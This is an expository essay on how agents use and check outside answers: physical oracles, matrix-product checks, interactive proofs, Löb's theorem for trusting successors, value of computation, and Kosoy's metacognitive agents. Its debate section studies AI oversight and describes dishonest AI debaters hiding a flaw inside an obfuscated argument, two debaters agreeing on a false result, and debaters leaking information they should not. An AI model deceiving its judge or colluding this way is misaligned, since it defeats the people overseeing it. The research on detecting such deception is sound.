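A doctor relies on other people's work both when she picks up a wrapped tongue depressor and when she sends a blood sample to the hospital laboratory. But with the blood sample, she also has to wait for the result and decide whether to believe it. *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (2014) gives the hospital laboratory as an example of an oracle, an outside source that answers questions of a fixed kind. Whoever asks doesn't need to know how the source works.

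In the standard model, the oracle machine, both the waiting and the believing are free. Alan Turing devised it by giving a Turing machine access to an outside source. De Brito, Costa and Poças (2022), in *The Power of Machines That Control Experiments*, describe a single query. The machine writes its question on a separate tape and enters a query state, and one step later it is in either a "yes" state or a "no" state. The price is one step even if no computer could ever work out the answer. With no restriction on the oracle, every yes-or-no problem therefore becomes solvable in polynomial time, as Whyman (2016), in *Physical Computation, P/poly and P/log*, points out. (A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length.)

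This way of counting suits theorists who want to know which problems would become easy if some other problem were easy. As a measure of an agent's resource use, it leaves out the time the source takes and the possibility that its answer is wrong.

### An experiment that takes longer to give finer answers

Beggs, Costa and colleagues, in *Computational complexity with experiments as oracles*, combined a Turing machine with a physical experiment. The machine asks its question by setting up the apparatus, and the answer is what happens next. In the version that Ambaram, Beggs and colleagues (2016), in *An Analogue-digital Model of Computation*, treat as typical, a cannon fires particles at a wedge with a rounded tip. The tip is at an unknown position y between 0 and 1. A particle that hits the wedge on one side of the tip bounces into one detector, and a particle that hits the other side bounces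 into the other. The machine measures y like this:

1. It writes a firing position z on its query tape in binary, starting with the midpoint, 1/2.
2. The apparatus moves the cannon to z and fires.
3. The machine waits up to a time limit T(k), where k is the number of binary digits in z. It counts this time as part of its own running time.
4. If a particle reaches a detector in time, the machine learns whether z is above or below y. Otherwise it receives the answer "time out".
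5. It keeps the half of the interval that contains y and fires from the middle of that half.

Each successful shot gives one more binary digit of y, but the shots take longer and longer. A particle that hits the rounded wedge near its tip comes almost straight back and drifts sideways slowly, so it takes a long time to reach a detector. For shots near the tip, the time lies between A/|y − z| and B/|y − z|, where A and B are constants. To find the k-th digit, the cannon has to fire from within about 2⁻ᵏ of the tip, so the shot takes a time of at least A × 2ᵏ. If A is one time unit, the shot takes about a thousand units for the tenth digit, a million for the twentieth and a billion for the thirtieth.

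A machine that must finish in polynomial time can therefore read very few digits. If its input has n symbols and it may use n² steps, it has time for a shot of length 2ᵏ only while k is at most 2 log₂ n. For an input of 1,000 symbols, that is about 20 digits, or about 30 if the machine may use n³ steps. Reading one digit for each input symbol would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The machine can extend its time limit by adding zeros to the end of z, which makes the query longer without moving the cannon. But if the limit grows only polynomially, the query would need exponentially many zeros, as Beggs, Costa and Tucker (2009) note in *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms*.

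Weighing something on a balance follows the same pattern, because the pans move more slowly the closer the two masses are to being equal. Locating the equator with a Foucault pendulum does too, because the pendulum's plane of swing turns more slowly at lower latitudes. Beggs, Costa and Tucker conjecture that every reasonable physical measurement takes time at least exponential in the number of digits. They base this on the reasonable experiments they examined, which all behave this way, so the conjecture could still fail for some other apparatus.

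The time needed for each digit depends on the details of the apparatus. If the wedge has a perfectly sharp tip, a shot takes about the same time wherever it lands, and n digits take about n shots. Whyman describes another idealised device, which holds a number between 0 and 1. In one step, it can double the number and drop the whole-number part, which brings the next binary digit to the front, so it also gives one digit per step. An agent that could rely on such equipment would spend the same time on every digit, while an agent with the rounded wedge spends twice as long on each digit as on the one before.

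### What a few digits are worth

Complexity theorists call this kind of help advice, a string that the machine receives along with its input and that depends only on the input's length. The class P/log* contains the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time with about log n bits of advice for inputs of length n. The same advice must also work for all shorter inputs. BPP//log* is the corresponding class for machines that toss coins and may err with a fixed probability below one half. In the scatter experiment, the position of the tip contains the advice.

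Ambaram and colleagues work out which problems the combined machine can solve in polynomial time under three assumptions about how precisely the cannon moves to z.

| Precision of the cannon | Problems solvable in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| Exact | P/log* |
| Off by a random amount, at most 2⁻ᵏ for a k-digit query | BPP//log* |
| Off by a random amount, up to the same ε every time | BPP//log* |

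All three results require a time limit that grows exponentially with k, and the last two also assume the machine can access the exact physical time. For a machine that can't, Ambaram and colleagues prove only a weaker upper bound, which allows (log n)² bits of advice.

A cannon with a permanent error of ε does as well as one whose error can shrink without limit, because the machine can fire at the same spot repeatedly and count how many particles go each way. It works out the tip's position from the proportions. To find ℓ digits of that position with a failure probability of at most 2⁻ʰ, it fires 2^(2ℓ+h) times. Ten digits with a failure probability of about one in a thousand take about a billion shots, while an exact cannon needs ten. But when ℓ is log₂ n, the number of shots is n² × 2ʰ, which is still polynomial in n. The machine also uses the random errors as the coin tosses it needs.

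Some quantities can't be measured to arbitrary precision. Beggs and colleagues (2009) studied an experiment that finds an unknown mass by firing test masses at it. They proved that for uncountably many masses, every experimental procedure determines only finitely many digits, however long it runs. If the test mass happens to equal the unknown one, the test particle stops and never reaches a detector, and the experimenter can't tell this apart from a particle that is moving very slowly.

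### Where the stored answers come from

Even a logarithmic number of digits can contain answers that no computer could find. For example, the position of the tip could record whether each program on a numbered list ever stops running. Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly for every program. In the scatter experiment, the researchers encode each bit of advice as three digits, 100 for a zero and 010 for a one, so that the tip never lies too close to a firing position. Each further answer then multiplies the waiting time by about eight. A billion time units are enough for about ten answers, and a thousand times as many allow about three more.

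Someone would first have to put the tip in exactly the right place. The logician Martin Davis raised this objection to an earlier model, a neural network whose connection strengths are real numbers with infinitely many digits. He argued that the network solves uncomputable problems only because its designers have already built in the solutions. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) applies a similar point to physical oracles. Even the logarithmic advice has to get into the device somehow, and for certain devices, manufacturing requires infinite precision, which outweighs the exponential resources needed for measuring.

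De Brito and colleagues confirm that the experiment adds no computing power by itself. When they put the tip at 1/2 and allow only time limits that the machine can count out exactly in its own steps, the machine can solve exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time unaided. If the time limit may be any increasing function, including ones that no program can compute, the machine can use polynomially many bits of advice, which is outside information supplied by the time limit.

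Davis also argued that nobody could verify in finite time that a machine's output was uncomputable. A similar difficulty arises with individual answers. If the oracle says that program number 7 stops, the agent can confirm this by running the program, though that may take a very long time. If the oracle says that the program never stops, running it cannot confirm the answer. The agent uses about the same resources to get either answer, but very different amounts to check them.

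### Checking a product without multiplying

Many answers are much cheaper to check than to find. An agent that receives the two primes behind an RSA key can multiply them and compare the result with the key. Matrix multiplication has no such obvious shortcut. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 10⁹ multiplications, because each of the million entries in the product is a sum of 1,000 products. Suppose that an agent sends matrices A and B to an outside machine and gets back a matrix C that should equal AB. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check C without computing AB:

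1. After receiving C, toss a coin 1,000 times and write the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the resulting column.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two final columns differ, reject C. If they agree, repeat with new coin tosses.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so each round takes three million and 20 rounds take 60 million, about one seventeenth of the work of computing the product.

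Each round catches a wrong C with probability at least one half. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say d in row i and column j. The i-th entry of Dr is d times the j-th coin toss, plus an amount that depends on the other tosses. Whatever that amount is, at most one result of the j-th toss can make the total zero. The probability that all 20 rounds miss the error is therefore at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

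For example, if A is (1, 2; 3, 4) and B is (5, 6; 7, 8), with semicolons separating rows, the correct product is (19, 22; 43, 50). Suppose the source returns a matrix C that has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), A times Br is (41, 93) but Cr is (41, 94), so the agent detects the error. With r = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), so the agent misses it.

Recomputing twenty entries of C would take far less computation, only 20,000 multiplications, but if C has a single wrong entry, this check misses it 99.998% of the time. Freivalds' test uses every entry of C in each comparison, so its guarantee holds for any wrong C, including one that someone designed to deceive.

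The guarantee requires the source to commit to C before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel. The agent also has to read all of C, which is a million numbers. Running 20 rounds of the test takes less computation than multiplying the matrices only if they are larger than about 60 by 60. If C fails the test, the agent knows that C is wrong but still doesn't have the product.

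### Questioning a source that knows more

Freivalds' test needs only the answer from the source. An agent can check much harder claims if it can ask follow-up questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power. The verifier uses randomness to choose its questions. With high probability, it must accept a true claim if the prover is honest and reject a false claim whatever the prover does.

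The main tool is the sum-check protocol. Suppose a prover claims to have added up a formula over every combination of zeros and ones for its variables. With 30 variables, there are about a billion terms. Two variables are enough to show the method. Let the formula be

> g(x, y) = x + 3y + 2xy

Its four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the correct sum is 10. A dishonest prover claims that it is 12, and the check proceeds as follows:

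1. The verifier asks for the sum over y only, as a formula in x. The true formula is 4x + 3, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 10. The prover needs them to add up to 12, so it has to send a false formula, such as 4x + 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The false formula gives 24, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 24. The true value is 23.
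3. The verifier asks for g(5, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 13y + 5, but the prover has to send another false one, such as 14y + 5.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and computes g(5, 7) itself. The result is 96, while the prover's formula gives 103.

After each false answer, the prover has to give another, until the verifier can check a single value of g. The lie goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick a number at which the true and false formulas agree, as they do at y = 0 in the third step. Two different formulas of degree d agree at no more than d points. With 30 variables, degree 3 in each and random choices among about 2⁶¹ numbers, the chance that the lie goes undetected is at most 90/2⁶¹, or about 4 in 10¹⁷. The arithmetic is then done modulo a large prime to keep the numbers short. The verifier goes through 30 short rounds and evaluates g once, while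 the prover has to add up the billion terms.

In 1990, Adi Shamir built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs that a verifier can check in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It includes deciding who wins many board games on boards of any size, as long as the number of moves is polynomially limited. A verifier can therefore check claims that would probably take it exponential time to establish alone.

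The theorem limits only the verifier's computation. Even an honest prover may need exponential time, so an agent can't use the result to delegate work to an ordinary computer. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed this in *Delegating Computation* (2008), which treats the computation as a circuit of S elementary operations arranged in d layers. The prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time is nearly proportional to the input length times a polynomial in d and log S. The protocol uses a sum-check to reduce a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer below, until it reaches the input, which the verifier can read directly.

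The verifier saves a lot of work when the circuit is wide and shallow. In the matrix example, all 10⁹ multiplications can happen in a single layer, and adding up 1,000 products in pairs takes ten more layers. If each step depends on the result of the one before, there are about as many layers as operations, and checking takes at least as much work as doing the computation. The prover also has to do extra work beyond the computation itself, which falls on whoever runs the outside machine. The first protocol allowed the prover a large overhead. In 2012, Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler reduced the prover's total work to about S log S for a circuit of size S.

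### Two sources that check each other

Interactive proofs require a precise problem. For claims in ordinary language, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In theory, such a debate lets a judge with polynomial time settle any question in PSPACE, but the honest debater may again need exponential time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes its model from Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's work. In its protocols, the honest debater has a winning strategy that runs in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

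A simplified case shows why a second source saves the judge so much work. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 2²⁰ steps, about a million. Each states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If they agree, their disagreement started in the second half; if not, it started in the first. They repeat this with the half where it started. After 20 rounds, they agree about the memory before one step and disagree about it afterwards, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater has to run the computation once and keep a record of it. Its opponent has to defend a wrong step no matter how long it computes.

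The judge must be right about that one step, and at least one debater must be honest, because two debaters that agreed on the same false result would give the judge nothing to check. The honest debater must also be able to find the mistake. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits its case into many plausible parts, and finding the flawed one would take far more computation than the honest debater has.

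In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result as showing that an honest debater can win with resources comparable to its opponent's, under certain stability assumptions. Roughly, these require that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The guarantee doesn't cover arguments that fail this condition, and the protocol doesn't remove the need to check whether an argument meets it. According to the 2026 paper, even when the verdict is correct, debaters who stay honest and keep to the task may still disclose information through the transcript that they shouldn't.

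Theorists have also begun to count the judge's effort separately. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is about how much human input reliable oversight requires. If the judge is a person, their time may be the scarcest resource, since debaters can buy more computing time but the judge can't easily work faster.

### Trusting reasoning that the agent cannot repeat

These checks all apply to claims that the agent can state in advance. Sometimes an agent has to approve a successor's judgment before it knows what the successor will have to decide. This is part of what MIRI calls robust delegation. An agent that could predict every decision of a more capable successor wouldn't need the successor, so it has to be confident that the successor will pursue the right goals without knowing what the successor will do. MIRI calls this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Testing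 the successor on sample problems, like recomputing 20 entries of a matrix, can find common faults but gives little evidence about rare ones.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why approving a successor is harder than approving an action. An agent needs a reason to think an action is right before approving it, but to hand over all further decisions, it has to affirm that any judgment the successor might make will be correct.

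For an agent that relies on proofs, this runs into a theorem of mathematical logic. Let T be a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and write □X for "T proves X". Suppose that the agent acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and that it wants to build a faster successor with the same rule. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if □(b is safe). To conclude that b really is safe, it also needs

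> □(b is safe) → b is safe

and it needs this for every b. Löb's theorem, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, is that if T proves □X → X, then T proves X. So T can vouch for its own proof of a statement only if it already proves the statement. If T vouched for its proofs in general, it would also do so for the statement 0 = 1, and would therefore prove that 0 = 1. The argument for the theorem is short:

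1. T can express a sentence L that refers to itself and is provably equivalent to □L → X.
2. If T proves L, it proves □L → X. It can also confirm its own proof of L, so it proves □L, and therefore X. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □X.
3. Now suppose that T proves □X → X. Combined with step 2, this gives □L → X, which is equivalent to L. So T proves L.
4. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. From □L and □L → X, it proves X.

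This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if T proves that system sound. That successor can approve only a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the one before. The agent could also have the successor submit every proof before acting on it. The agent could then check each proof itself, which is usually much easier than finding it, and wouldn't need to trust T's proofs in general. But it would have to be present and spend resources checking the proof for every action, which gives up much of the benefit of delegating.

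The obstacle also affects agents that don't search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once agents can form self-referring sentences like L. It offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013 and gave two constructions that partly avoid it. In each, an infinite series of agents can prove that activating the next one is justified, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. But if agents can trust their successors too easily, a different problem arises, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point and accepts that its successor will make sure this happens. The agent can then leave the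 button alone. Every later agent can reason the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

Another reply is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Their approach fits real agents better, since few of them act only on proofs. Even without the obstacle, however, an agent still needs evidence that a particular successor is likely to be right.

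*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lowers the requirement further, to approximate trust over a limited number of steps, since the obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor. An agent that wants to rely on the successor for longer would have to renew that trust each time the period ends, so it would keep using resources on checks for as long as it delegates.

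## What changes when an agent can run programs on an attached computer?

An outside answer that takes time to arrive and effort to check is worth having only if it improves the agent's decision by more than it costs. The same is true of thinking. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a rule for choosing computations, based on what they called the value of computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the rule for an agent that has beliefs b and can perform a computation c before it chooses an action a. When the agent acts straight after the computation, the value is

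> VOC(c, b) = E[maxₐ U(a | b′)] − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c)

Here b′ stands for the agent's beliefs after the computation, and U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given beliefs b. The agent doesn't know in advance what the computation will find, so E averages over the possible results. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and when no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts. If the agent would choose the same action whatever the result, the first two terms cancel and the computation has a negative value.

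Economists applied this rule to buying information before it was applied to thinking. *Selecting Computations* (2012) traces the rule to Howard's information value theory of 1966 and to Matheson, who noted in 1968 that choosing computations is itself a decision problem.

### Thinking or using a tool

Suppose a correct answer to a question is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth nothing. The agent can answer immediately, think first, or use a tool. The resources needed to use the tool include those for access and checking.

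| Option | Probability of being right | Cost | Expected net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.6 | 0 | 60 |
| Think, then answer | 0.7 | 5 | 65 |
| Use the tool, then answer | 0.9 | 11 | 79 |
| Use a tool that returns nothing half the time | 0.75 | 11 | 64 |

Thinking has a value of 5 and the reliable tool a value of 19, so the agent should use the tool. If the tool returns nothing half the time at the same cost, the agent must use its first answer in those cases. Its overall chance of being right is then 0.75, halfway between 0.9 and 0.6, and its net payoff falls to 64, one point less than from thinking. To match thinking, the tool would have to return a result about 53% of the time.

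That comparison allows only one step before the answer. If the agent can still think after a failed call, trying the tool first yields an average of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 65 − 11 = 66.5, which beats thinking alone. If each retry is as likely to work as the first call, calling until one works is better still, because it takes two calls on average and nets 90 − 22 = 68. But if the tool failed because its server is down for the day, every further call that day wastes 11.

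*Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation by what the agent gains if it continues optimally afterwards. The agent then faces a sequential decision problem in which the states are its beliefs and the moves are computations, each with a negative reward equal to its cost. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that solving this problem optimally is intractable, so practical methods often look only one step ahead. In the example, that gives 65 instead of 68, but in approximate planning, agents that use such methods still outperform agents that don't weigh their computations at all.

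Researchers have begun to build the rule into language models. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* trains a model with a reward for each chain of reasoning. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, write this reward as the increase in the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, minus γ times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the chain. If a chain raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.7, the logarithm rises by about 0.15, so with γ at 0.001 the reward is positive only if the chain is shorter than about 150 tokens. Models trained this way write shorter chains for easier problems. The formula counts only internal time, so it would need more terms for a tool that the model has to wait for or check.

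*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gives the agent an explicit part for choosing what to work on. This agent did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three models. It also used more of its allowance, so some of the gain may come from doing more work as well as from choosing it better.

So far, a computation has mattered only for the current decision, but its result may also be useful later. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) studies agents that keep programs, data and unfinished computations from one decision to the next. For such an agent, building something now can be worthwhile because it helps with later decisions.

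### The core and the envelope

In 2019, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a theory of agents that accumulate knowledge about computations. In this theory, a learning agent (the core) can run programs on an attached computer (the envelope). She named the theory Turing reinforcement learning because it connects a reinforcement learner to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she calls such systems metacognitive agents. She dropped the old name because "reinforcement learning" suggests that the agent can recover from any mistake while it learns, and she wants the theory to cover agents that can't.

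The core is the fixed part of the algorithm. It treats the envelope as part of its environment, so it has two interfaces. Kosoy writes the actions as A = A₀ × A₁ and the observations as O = O₀ × O₁, where 0 marks the external interface and 1 the internal one. A robot's core might turn a wheel (A₀) and start a program (A₁) in the same cycle, then receive a camera image (O₀) and the output of a program it started earlier (O₁).

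The core starts out with stronger beliefs about the envelope than about the rest of its environment. It knows that computations give consistent answers, so a program that printed 7 yesterday will print 7 again on the same input. It learns almost everything else about programs by running them. Kosoy writes Γ for the set of all possible ways to assign an output to every program. Exactly one member of Γ is correct. The core's hypotheses usually narrow Γ down without identifying that member. For example, the core might believe that two programs always agree before it knows what either of them prints.

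These beliefs can also be about the outside world. If the core believes that the tides follow program P, it can use what it learns about P to update its beliefs about the tides, and it can revise its beliefs about P when it observes a tide it didn't expect.

This partly solves a problem from the first section, that an agent with only enough compute for simple hypotheses must expect all of them to be false. The hypothesis "the world behaves like program P" can be simple even if P takes far too long to run. If the world is computable, some hypothesis of this form is exactly right, though the core still doesn't know what the program will do. But no computer can work out the output of every program, so the core can never have a complete and correct description of Γ. Kosoy therefore works with incomplete hypotheses, which describe some regularities and leave the rest unspecified. In infra-Bayesianism,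 the framework she uses for them, a hypothesis is typically a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

### Deciding which programs to run

The designer of an ordinary learner fixes how it will use its computing time by choosing its prior. The learner has to keep evaluating every hypothesis in the prior and can never consider one that was left out. In Hutter's AIXItl, for example, every program in the pool gets up to t steps in every cycle, whether or not its advice matters at that moment.

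A learner with a million steps per cycle has room for 1,000 hypotheses that need 1,000 steps each. A hypothesis that needs five million steps doesn't fit, even if it is true and the learner needs its prediction only once a month. With an envelope of the same speed, the core can store that hypothesis as a short description and run it on the envelope for five cycles when the prediction matters. The envelope is free for other programs the rest of the month.

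Kosoy calls the first kind of allocation static. In her model, allocation is dynamic because the core chooses which programs to run and when. This brings back the problem of valuing computations, for which the core has to learn a good policy from experience. She expected the approach to give better guarantees than classical reinforcement learning with the same resources, though she had not worked out the details when she proposed it.

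### A slow short program and a fast long one

Kosoy illustrates the advantage with two programs. Her example describes a way for an agent to learn a great deal about a situation by reasoning before observing it, as Abram Demski had suggested an agent can.

Suppose the environment satisfies a hypothesis H₁, which involves the output of a program P₁. P₁ is short but slow, and a longer program, P₂, computes the same function quickly. In chess endgames, for example, a short program can contain the rules and search every continuation to the end, while a much longer one looks up the position in a stored table.

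H₁ is simple, so the agent can learn it from few observations, but P₁ may not finish before the agent has to act. H₂, which uses P₂ in place of P₁, gives its predictions in time, but it is so complex that the agent would need a great many observations to learn it directly. The agent can instead learn a third hypothesis, M, that the two programs are equivalent. M is also complex, but it is purely mathematical, so the agent can learn it by running programs in its free time. Together, H₁ and M guarantee the same payoff as H₂.

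An example with invented figures illustrates how much this can save. Suppose P₁ takes 100 bits to write down and P₂ takes 10,000, and each observation of the world or of a program's output rules out half of the remaining hypotheses. The agent gets one observation of the world a day and must make decisions within a second, and P₁ takes a minute to run.

| What the agent learns | Observations of the world | Runs of P₁ | Learning time | Predictions arrive in time? |
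|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ only | 100 | None | 100 days | No |
| H₂ directly | 10,000 | None | 27 years | Yes |
| H₁ and M | 100 | 10,000 | 100 days, plus a week of computing | Yes |

Kosoy turns this into a general requirement that counts mathematical and physical samples separately. For any mathematical hypothesis M and any hypothesis H about the world, the agent should learn to exploit the two together once it has enough mathematical samples for the complexity of M and enough physical samples for the complexity of H. The complexity of M then no longer increases the number of physical samples the agent needs.

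The halving assumption doesn't always hold. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an agent that has to enter a password and learns only whether the whole password was right. A 20-bit password is short, but guessing it takes about half a million attempts on average. The same can happen in the envelope if a program gives an informative output on only one input in a million.

The sample budgets also don't count all the computation the agent needs. In the example, 10,000 runs of P₁ may be enough to single out P₂, but the agent still has to find it among some 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, which is too many to check one by one. It needs a class of programs that it can learn efficiently.

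Finite automata are one such class. A learner can efficiently identify an unknown automaton if it can ask two kinds of question. It can run the automaton on an input of its choice, or it can propose a complete automaton and, if the proposal is wrong, receive an input on which the proposed automaton fails. The number of questions needed is polynomial in the number of states of the smallest correct automaton. The agent can use the envelope to answer the first kind directly. For the second, it can use its current guess to predict the outputs of programs that come up anyway, and treat each wrong prediction as a counterexample. Kosoy leaves open whether an agent could base its planning on such a method.

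### What the best policy may know

Kosoy wants a regret bound, a guarantee that limits how much less a learner earns than the best policy would. Its strength depends on what the best policy is allowed to know about programs.

Imagine a lock whose code is a single binary digit that changes every day. The code on day n is the output of a program P on the input n. The agent gets one try a day and earns a point whenever it opens the lock. Over 1,000 days, there are three standards to compare it with:

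- If the hypothesis leaves out the envelope's content, it says only that each code is 0 or 1. The best guarantee then comes from tossing a coin, which earns 500 points on average. An agent that never runs a program meets this standard, so it is too weak.
- If the best policy knows the output of every program from the start, it earns 1,000 points, even when P would take longer than the age of the universe to run. No feasible learner could match this in general. Kosoy notes that requiring it leads back to agents like AIXI.
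- In a metacognitive regret bound, the hypothesis says that the code matches P's output but doesn't say what that output is. The best policy has to find out by running programs. If P takes an hour, that policy can open the lock every day. If P is far too slow and the hypothesis contains no shortcut, the standard stays at 500.

Formally, Kosoy's hypotheses assign to each policy a set of probability distributions over pairs, each made up of a member of Γ and a history of actions and observations. The first standard discards Γ and keeps only the external part of the history. The second fixes Γ at its true member. Neither gives the same result as the third. (In principle, one can rewrite a metacognitive bound as an ordinary infra-Bayesian one. Kosoy says that the hypotheses would have such a peculiar form that nobody would arrive at them without starting from metacognitive agents.)

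For this comparison, she counts both the core and the envelope as inside the agent, though the core treats the envelope as part of its surroundings.

### Comparison with logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is an earlier MIRI theory of how to learn about computations. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats these probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices ignored a simple pattern forever, a trader could keep profiting from it, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

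*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says logical induction may be useful for metacognitive agents, but gives four reasons not to rely on it alone. The first is that its guarantee covers only the quality of beliefs. The agent at the lock is trying to earn points, and for that it may need accurate beliefs about only a few programs.

Kosoy also notes that the guarantee holds in the limit and gives no useful rate of learning. The algorithm learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, and she expects this to be astronomically inefficient. If the theorem about today's code is a million places down the list, the agent can't move it forward. A metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run.

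Third, she argues that logical induction in its present form doesn't address computational complexity, but she ultimately wants models that real machines could run.

The fourth is that it doesn't use what it has learned to improve the way it learns. In Kosoy's framework, a program can represent a whole set of beliefs about the world, and the core can hypothesize that those beliefs are correct. She has sketched a definition under which an agent that learns such a hypothesis must be able to use it as the starting point for further learning.

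Demski defended logical induction in his 2019 discussion with Kosoy. He granted that it is infeasible and that people must reason in some other way, but he valued it for showing how mathematical conjecture can be rational and for giving a precise idea of what it would mean to do the task well. He thought it was a separate question whether it also helps to prove bounds on reward. He added that an agent can practise on programs it can run and apply what it learns to programs it can't run.

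Kosoy agreed with this last idea but didn't think it required formal logic. She also said that logical induction had influenced her move towards incomplete hypotheses. Her second and third points describe goals that her own framework hasn't reached either, since it has no proven learning rates or feasible algorithm for the general case. In a later review of the agenda, she reports that newer work on infra-Bayesian regret bounds has important connections to Garrabrant's theory and begins to give a unified picture of the two approaches.

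### Results up to 2026

The two-budget requirement is still a goal without a proof. In the same review, Kosoy says that metacognitive agents seem increasingly important but have yet to be analyzed in depth.

Another open question is whether an agent with spare computing time ever runs out of mathematics to learn. Kosoy conjectures that it doesn't. In her first version of the conjecture, every true hypothesis about programs has a true refinement that contains more information. This is trivially correct, because the agent can always add one more memorised fact. Requiring infinitely many new facts doesn't help much, since a single fact such as 2 + 2 = 4 determines the output of every program that begins by testing it.

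The current version requires a refinement that the agent could not reach by adding any finite set of observations to its existing beliefs. Kosoy thinks this requirement is very probably met but hasn't proved it. Even if it is met, the extra structure might never help the agent earn anything, and then computing it would have no value.

Work since 2025 has mostly been on foundations. Kosoy's list of posts includes two papers from that year, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* and *Ambiguous Online Learning*. The first extends a very general theory of regret bounds to infra-Bayesian agents.

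More recently, *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives algorithms that predict a sequence of symbols using little time and memory. The number of mistakes they make depends on how short certain kinds of description of the sequence can be. One kind is a straight-line program, a list of definitions that each give a single symbol or join two earlier pieces. Twenty-two definitions are enough for a sequence of about a million alternating zeros and ones: one for each of the two symbols, one for the pair 01, and 19 that each double the previous piece.

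Kosoy announced *Stringological sequence prediction I* as a step towards closing the gap between theory and usable algorithms. Earlier models in her programme were either very simple or computationally infeasible. The new algorithms handle only deterministic sequences and don't choose actions. She plans to extend them to more powerful descriptions and to reinforcement learning, and then to metacognitive agents.

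Other researchers have built a working infra-Bayesian agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). At each step, the agent calculates each candidate policy's lowest reward across the environments the agent considers possible, follows the policy for which that reward is highest, and updates its beliefs after the next observation. This procedure uses only the external interface and doesn't include running programs to learn from their output.

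*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for agents whose own reasoning does count towards their resource use. These agents are language models with fixed weights that write reusable instructions for themselves. The bound compares such an agent with other complete procedures, each of which acts from the start and faces the consequences of its own actions. Each procedure must also stay within a hard budget after every task, including the resources used on failed attempts.

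The agent's average disadvantage approaches zero over time if five quantities become negligible relative to the number of tasks. Two of them depend on how long the agent keeps the same instructions, and reducing one increases the other. If the agent keeps its instructions for b tasks at a time, each changeover may lose up to h units of reward, or h/b per task. A larger b reduces this loss but delays useful changes. If there are S useful changes in T tasks, the delays may lose up to bS/T per task. With h = 1, S = 10 and a million tasks, changing every 10 tasks can lose 0.1 per task through changeovers alone, while changing every 1,000 tasks loses at most 0.011 per task from changeovers and delays combined. If b stays fixed as the number of tasks grows, the average loss from changeovers does not shrink toward zero.

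Li and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, so the bound very likely follows from its conditions. They also constructed one example that meets those conditions, but neither the proofs nor the example shows that a particular language agent does. The theorem doesn't cover beliefs about what programs will output, so it doesn't establish Kosoy's two budgets.

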